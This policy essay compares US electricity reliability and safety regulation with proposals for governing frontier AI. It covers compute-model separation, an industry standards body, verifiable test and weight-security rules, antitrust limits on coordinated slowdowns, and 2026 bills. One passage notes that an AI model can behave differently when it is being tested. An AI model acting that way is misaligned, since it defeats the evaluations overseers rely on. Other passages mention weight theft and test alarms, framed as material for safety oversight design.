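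If compute were separated from models, much more of the hazard would depend on both companies. The developer would train and test the model, while the compute provider guarded the machines that held its weights. If thieves copied the weights because of the provider's poor security, a regulator might make the developer withdraw the model. The developer would lose its sales but might still owe the provider rent under a take-or-pay contract. The provider could have prevented the theft, but it would lose very little unless the contract made it pay.

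Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so they have something to lose when it withdraws a model. Congresswoman Jayapal's framework would ban such shareholdings. That might stop cloud companies from favouring their partners, but it would also remove one of their reasons to care whether a partner's model is secure.

The Texas problem would probably be worse in AI, whether or not compute is separated from models. A Texas plant that prepares for a freeze can earn $45 million when the freeze comes. A developer that spends heavily to prevent a catastrophe earns nothing extra if a rival's model causes one, and may have to withdraw its own models while the government investigates. It also can't charge for its caution in advance, because most of the people it protects are not its customers.

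Separation could make this worse by leaving developers with less to lose. In the earlier example, a test is worth $50 million a year to society because it halves the chance of a $100 billion disaster. If the developer is worth $40 billion and would go bankrupt in a disaster, the test is worth only $20 million a year to its shareholders. A parent the size of Google could lose the full $100 billion and survive, so it might have reason to pay for the whole test if courts held it responsible for its subsidiary's model.

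The closest AI equivalent of a reactor sale would be Google selling Gemini to one buyer, along with the data centers that hold its weights and the staff who guard them. The buyer would own both compute and models, which a separation law would forbid.

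## Standards bodies, regulators and coordination between competitors

A failure at a power plant can black out millions of people who have no contract with it. American electricity companies therefore also follow common reliability rules, which were voluntary until 2007 and are now enforced with fines. Some people want AI developers to adopt common safety rules. The electricity rules are a partly useful model, but they mostly coordinate companies that share a physical grid. Common AI safety rules would need direct competitors to agree with each other, which American competition law may forbid.

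### How the reliability rules became mandatory

Utilities founded the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, three years after a blackout hit the Northeast, while Congress was considering a bill to put a federal commission in charge of reliability. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman) describes NERC as the industry's way of heading off that bill. NERC wrote guidelines and relied on its members to follow them. Most had good reason to, because regulated utilities could pass the cost on to customers and didn't want a neighbour's carelessness to black them out.

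Competition in generation weakened this arrangement. Independent power plants couldn't recover their costs through regulated bills, so a federal task force concluded in 1998 that voluntary compliance was "clearly unsustainable". NERC had also decided that peer pressure would no longer be enough, and in 1999 it led a group of companies in drafting a law to make the rules binding. Congress didn't pass such a law until after the 2003 blackout.

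The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power, to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006 and then made most of its voluntary standards mandatory. The standards apply to every owner, operator and user of the high-voltage system, so a company must comply whether it sells or keeps its power plants.

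Any NERC member can ask for a new standard. A committee with two members from each of ten industry segments drafts it, and more than 400 registered companies and agencies vote on it. If the standard wins two-thirds of the weighted vote, NERC's trustees can accept or reject it but not change it. FERC makes the final decision, but it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise and can only send back a standard it dislikes.

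Regional organisations carry out most inspections. When they find a breach, they can propose a fine, which goes through NERC to FERC before it takes effect. The 2005 law allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised the limit by more than half. In 2009, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

### Whether industry rules favour incumbents

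Macey and colleagues argue that this process favours the big, established utilities. A solar company usually votes only as a generator, while a utility that also owns lines and serves customers can vote in each of those segments. The utility often has influence in the regional organisations, which also vote.

The voting formula shows how this can amount to a veto. A segment with at least ten voters counts as 1, and a smaller one counts as 0.1 for each voter. On the membership figures that Macey and colleagues give, five segments are full-sized and the other five have 26 voters between them:

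$$5 + 26 \times 0.1 = 7.6, \qquad \tfrac{2}{3} \times 7.6 \approx 5.07$$

Opponents can block a standard with a little more than 2.53 segment votes. If everyone votes and the established utilities control the segments for transmission owners and for companies that serve customers, they have 2 segment votes. They then need only slightly more than half of the generators' votes to block any standard they dislike.

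NERC has also been slow. In 2010 its standards took an average of 21.7 months to get through the process. NERC studied the problems that solar plants and batteries can cause on the grid, but in 2022 FERC found that this work hadn't fixed the most common ones and proposed giving NERC 90 days to produce a plan. FERC had also repeatedly recommended mandatory winter protection for power plants, but NERC began writing such a standard only after the 2021 Texas blackout.

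The solar plant example supports the charge of bias better than the winter protection example. Winter rules would have cost the established utilities money too, so the delay looks more like an industry avoiding an expense than incumbents keeping out newcomers. And any process that needs approval from two-thirds of 400 voters will be slow, regardless of who the voters are.

NERC's defenders reply that the people who run the grid understand it best. An industry representative told FERC in 2010 that FERC could never duplicate the industry's expertise, and FERC does have trouble hiring engineers, because companies pay them more. Macey and colleagues accept that this is the best argument for NERC. They would keep NERC as an adviser but let FERC write the standards, or at least put more public representatives on NERC's board. This seems sensible, because engineers can advise on how a plant can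 survive a freeze, but their employers shouldn't have the final say on whether to pay for the protection.

### An AI body on the same model

The nearest thing to a proposal for an AI version of NERC comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggested that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. He also wants each developer to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access the developer's own employees have. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has committed unilaterally to giving this access.

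Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. NERC's early history supports him. Before 2005 it had experts, written standards and reviews by other utilities, but investigators of the 2003 blackout found that it had no authority to enforce the standards.

Macey and colleagues list three conditions under which an industry can regulate itself, and AI meets them unevenly. The first is expertise that outsiders lack, which AI developers have. The second is a reason to police one another. Nuclear companies have one because a meltdown at any reactor could ruin them all. Amodei uses similar reasoning in urging each of the few leading AI developers to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. But a developer can also gain customers when something goes wrong at a rival.

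The third condition, that the industry and the public want roughly the same thing, is the one AI meets least well. A utility sells more electricity by keeping its plants running, while a developer that spends another two months on testing sells less, at least during that time. An AI standards body would therefore need a stronger government partner than NERC has, one that can write a rule itself if the industry won't.

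If an AI standards body had separate voting segments for chips, clouds and models, Google could vote in all three, much as an integrated utility votes in several segments at NERC. A law separating compute from models would reduce this advantage, but so would giving each corporate group one vote, which would be much easier than breaking up Google.

### What a standard could require

Because AI disasters are too rare to count, an AI standard would have to require actions that an inspector can verify. Many of NERC's standards already work like this, and they have plausible AI equivalents:

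| Subject | Electricity | AI | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Operators train in standard ways of giving and confirming orders | A test stops after a serious alarm until someone outside the team clears it | Compare alarm logs with records of who restarted the test |
| Tests | Owners regularly test the devices that disconnect faulty equipment | Developers run agreed tests before releasing a model and before using a powerful prototype internally | Repeat some tests and add secret ones |
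| Security | Companies protect control systems against malicious software | Two people must approve any copying of weights, and the contract states what the cloud company guards | Hire specialists to attempt a break-in |
| Reporting | Companies report major disturbances quickly | Developers and cloud companies each report a break-in within three days | Compare the two companies' reports |

The rule about alarms might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI let its test continue after the first alarm. But if every alarm stopped a test, engineers who kept losing days of work would be tempted to make the alarms less sensitive. The standard would have to specify which alarms should stop a test, and someone would have to watch for changes to the alarms.

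Investigators in 2004 complained that NERC's standards were often administrative and technical rather than aimed at results. That is a fair complaint about electricity, where regulators can measure results. In AI, checking that developers follow procedures may be the best a regulator can do for now, but a developer could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model because the tests missed something.

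Slow standard-setting would be a bigger problem for AI than for electricity. If a standard took 21.7 months, developers would have replaced the models it was written for several times by the time it was finished. Rules about who can stop a test or copy the weights would remain useful for fairly long, but a list of forbidden prompts would be out of date before the vote on the standard.

### Wiring codes and product tests

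Electricity also kills people when the supply is working normally. A frayed cord can start a fire and a faulty heater can electrocute someone in the bath, but neither counts toward the outage figures. These hazards look more like AI safety failures than blackouts do. The United States deals with them through separate rules that have little to do with NERC, FERC or unbundling.

Insurers strongly influenced those rules because they paid for the fire damage. In 1894, with insurers' backing, the electrical engineer William Merrill founded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tests products, lets manufacturers put its mark on those that pass, and later inspects factories to check that what they sell matches what it tested. The first National Electrical Code, a book of rules for wiring buildings, came out in 1897. A private association now revises it every three years, with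 manufacturers, electricians, inspectors and insurers on its committees. The code becomes law only where a state or city adopts it. Local inspectors then check new wiring, and utilities commonly refuse to connect a building until the inspectors approve it.

The code can also require a device that limits the harm when something else fails. A ground-fault circuit interrupter compares the current flowing out to an appliance with the current flowing back. If about five thousandths of an ampere doesn't return, it may be passing through a person, and the device cuts the power within a fraction of a second. The code began requiring these devices for some outdoor sockets in the early 1970s and later for bathrooms, garages and kitchens. Nobody had to predict which appliance would fail. An AI standard could similarly require limits on what an agent can reach, so that a badly trained one does less damage.

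Separating power generation from the lines made almost no difference to electrical safety rules. A toaster has to be safe whether or not the company that generates the power also owns the lines, and states that broke up their utilities kept their wiring codes. If the risks of shock and fire are the better comparison for AI safety, electricity gives little reason to expect a safety benefit, or much harm, from separating compute from models.

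The comparison with electrical safety testing also has limits. Unlike a toaster, an AI model can behave differently when it is being tested, and it can gain new abilities when someone connects it to other software. House fires are common enough for insurers to estimate what a precaution is worth, but AI disasters are not. Manufacturers also pay the laboratory that tests their products. Underwriters Laboratories has a reputation to protect, but an AI developer choosing among new testing companies might hire the most lenient.

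The utility's refusal to connect an uninspected building does suggest a role for compute providers. A law could forbid them to run a powerful model for the public until an approved inspector had passed it. The provider would only need to check the certificate, not judge the model. An independent cloud provider might be less tempted than Google to overlook a missing certificate for Gemini, though it would also lose revenue by refusing to run the model. In either case, most of the benefit would come from the inspection.

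### The dispute over slowing down together

A developer can use a safety test to find out whether its model is ready, but the test doesn't remove the fear that a rival will get ahead in the meantime. To remove that fear, developers need some assurance about one another. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that over 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government for tools to slow AI if necessary.

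Their bosses joined in on September 12. Amodei published his essay that morning, and within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly endorsed it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was just a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

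Antitrust law may prevent competing AI companies from agreeing to delay their models. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to sell less or hold back a better product is close to the standard example. Anthropic can legally delay its own model, as it has done, but if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay theirs together, they could be sued. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

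In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had already warned AI companies about sharing information and collaborating unlawfully (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported in September that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill.

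AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", evidently suspecting that the leading developers wanted to protect their position (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

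By September 21, nine days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying customers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Four executives praising an essay isn't much evidence of one, but even a weak lawsuit can lead a company's lawyers to tell its safety staff to stop calling their counterparts at competitors.

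Some critics of the exemption would still let the companies talk. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, call the request "a ruse". They propose putting a structure around the companies' safety talks until Washington has leaders who are willing to take charge (Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). Such talks could cover a good deal without an exemption. Developers could tell one another about a new way around their safeguards, or compare methods for containing agents, without discussing prices or release dates. Having a government official in the room would make it harder for them to drift from safety to commercial matters.

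Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. Several wanted guidance instead, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a specific plan. One thought a standard-setting organisation could work under current law. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

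One of the experts cited a 1978 Supreme Court case that shows why guidance might not be enough. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument. A common test has a better chance of surviving an antitrust challenge, since each company remains free to compete once its model passes.

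The critics seem right to distrust a broad exemption, because the companies that would set the pace would also profit if nobody could catch up with them. But if the exemption is refused and no regulator takes its place, each developer would have to slow down alone, and competition gives it a strong incentive not to.

### What a split would do to coordination

A law that separated compute from models would leave the legal risk of agreements between competing AI developers mostly unchanged. If Google sold its cloud business, Gemini's developer would still compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, so an agreement among the three would carry the same risk.

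Separating AI compute from AI models could make voluntary coordination between developers a little harder. Advocates of separation hope it will bring more developers into the market, which might be good for customers, but it would also increase the number of pairs of companies that have to trust each other. Four developers make six pairs, and eight make 28. Small developers trying to catch up also have less reason than leaders to accept a slower pace.

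A split would also turn some decisions inside Google into contracts between companies. Google can currently decide on its own to give Gemini fewer chips for six months. After a split, the cloud company and the developer would have to agree to this, and if the same cloud company made similar arrangements with several developers, a court might ask whether it was helping them collude. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google's former cloud business agreed to ration chips for everyone, that would also be an agreement between competitors, but between cloud providers rather than developers.

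Independent clouds could help if the government set the pace itself, because a regulator could check developers' reports against the clouds' bills.

The electricity industry avoided much of the antitrust difficulty because its common rules became law. A utility that trims its trees because a federal standard requires it isn't conspiring with other utilities. A legal requirement to pass a test before release, or even a legal limit on the pace of development, would work the same way. Developers could each comply without coordinating, and they are free to lobby for it together. But it wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

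### Bills before Congress

No such American regulator exists yet. *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals as of December 4, 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it does not settle how a developer would know in advance what might get its model blocked. Anthropic complained of this problem after the government's June order. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which would address Karpf's objection to Amodei's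 version. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being instructed to.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to settling the antitrust dispute, because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. A narrower bill, H.R. 9914, deals with how antitrust law applies to companies that share information about the risks of their models. Its sponsor introduced it on July 23, and Policy Soup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026) lists it as before the House Judiciary Committee. The bill might make developers more willing to warn one another about flaws, but judging by its title, it covers only sharing information about risks, not agreements to slow down.

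All three major proposals would give the government more direct control than FERC has over NERC, because none depends on an industry vote. But they may not be much faster. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, only a few months less than NERC's average for a single standard in 2010.
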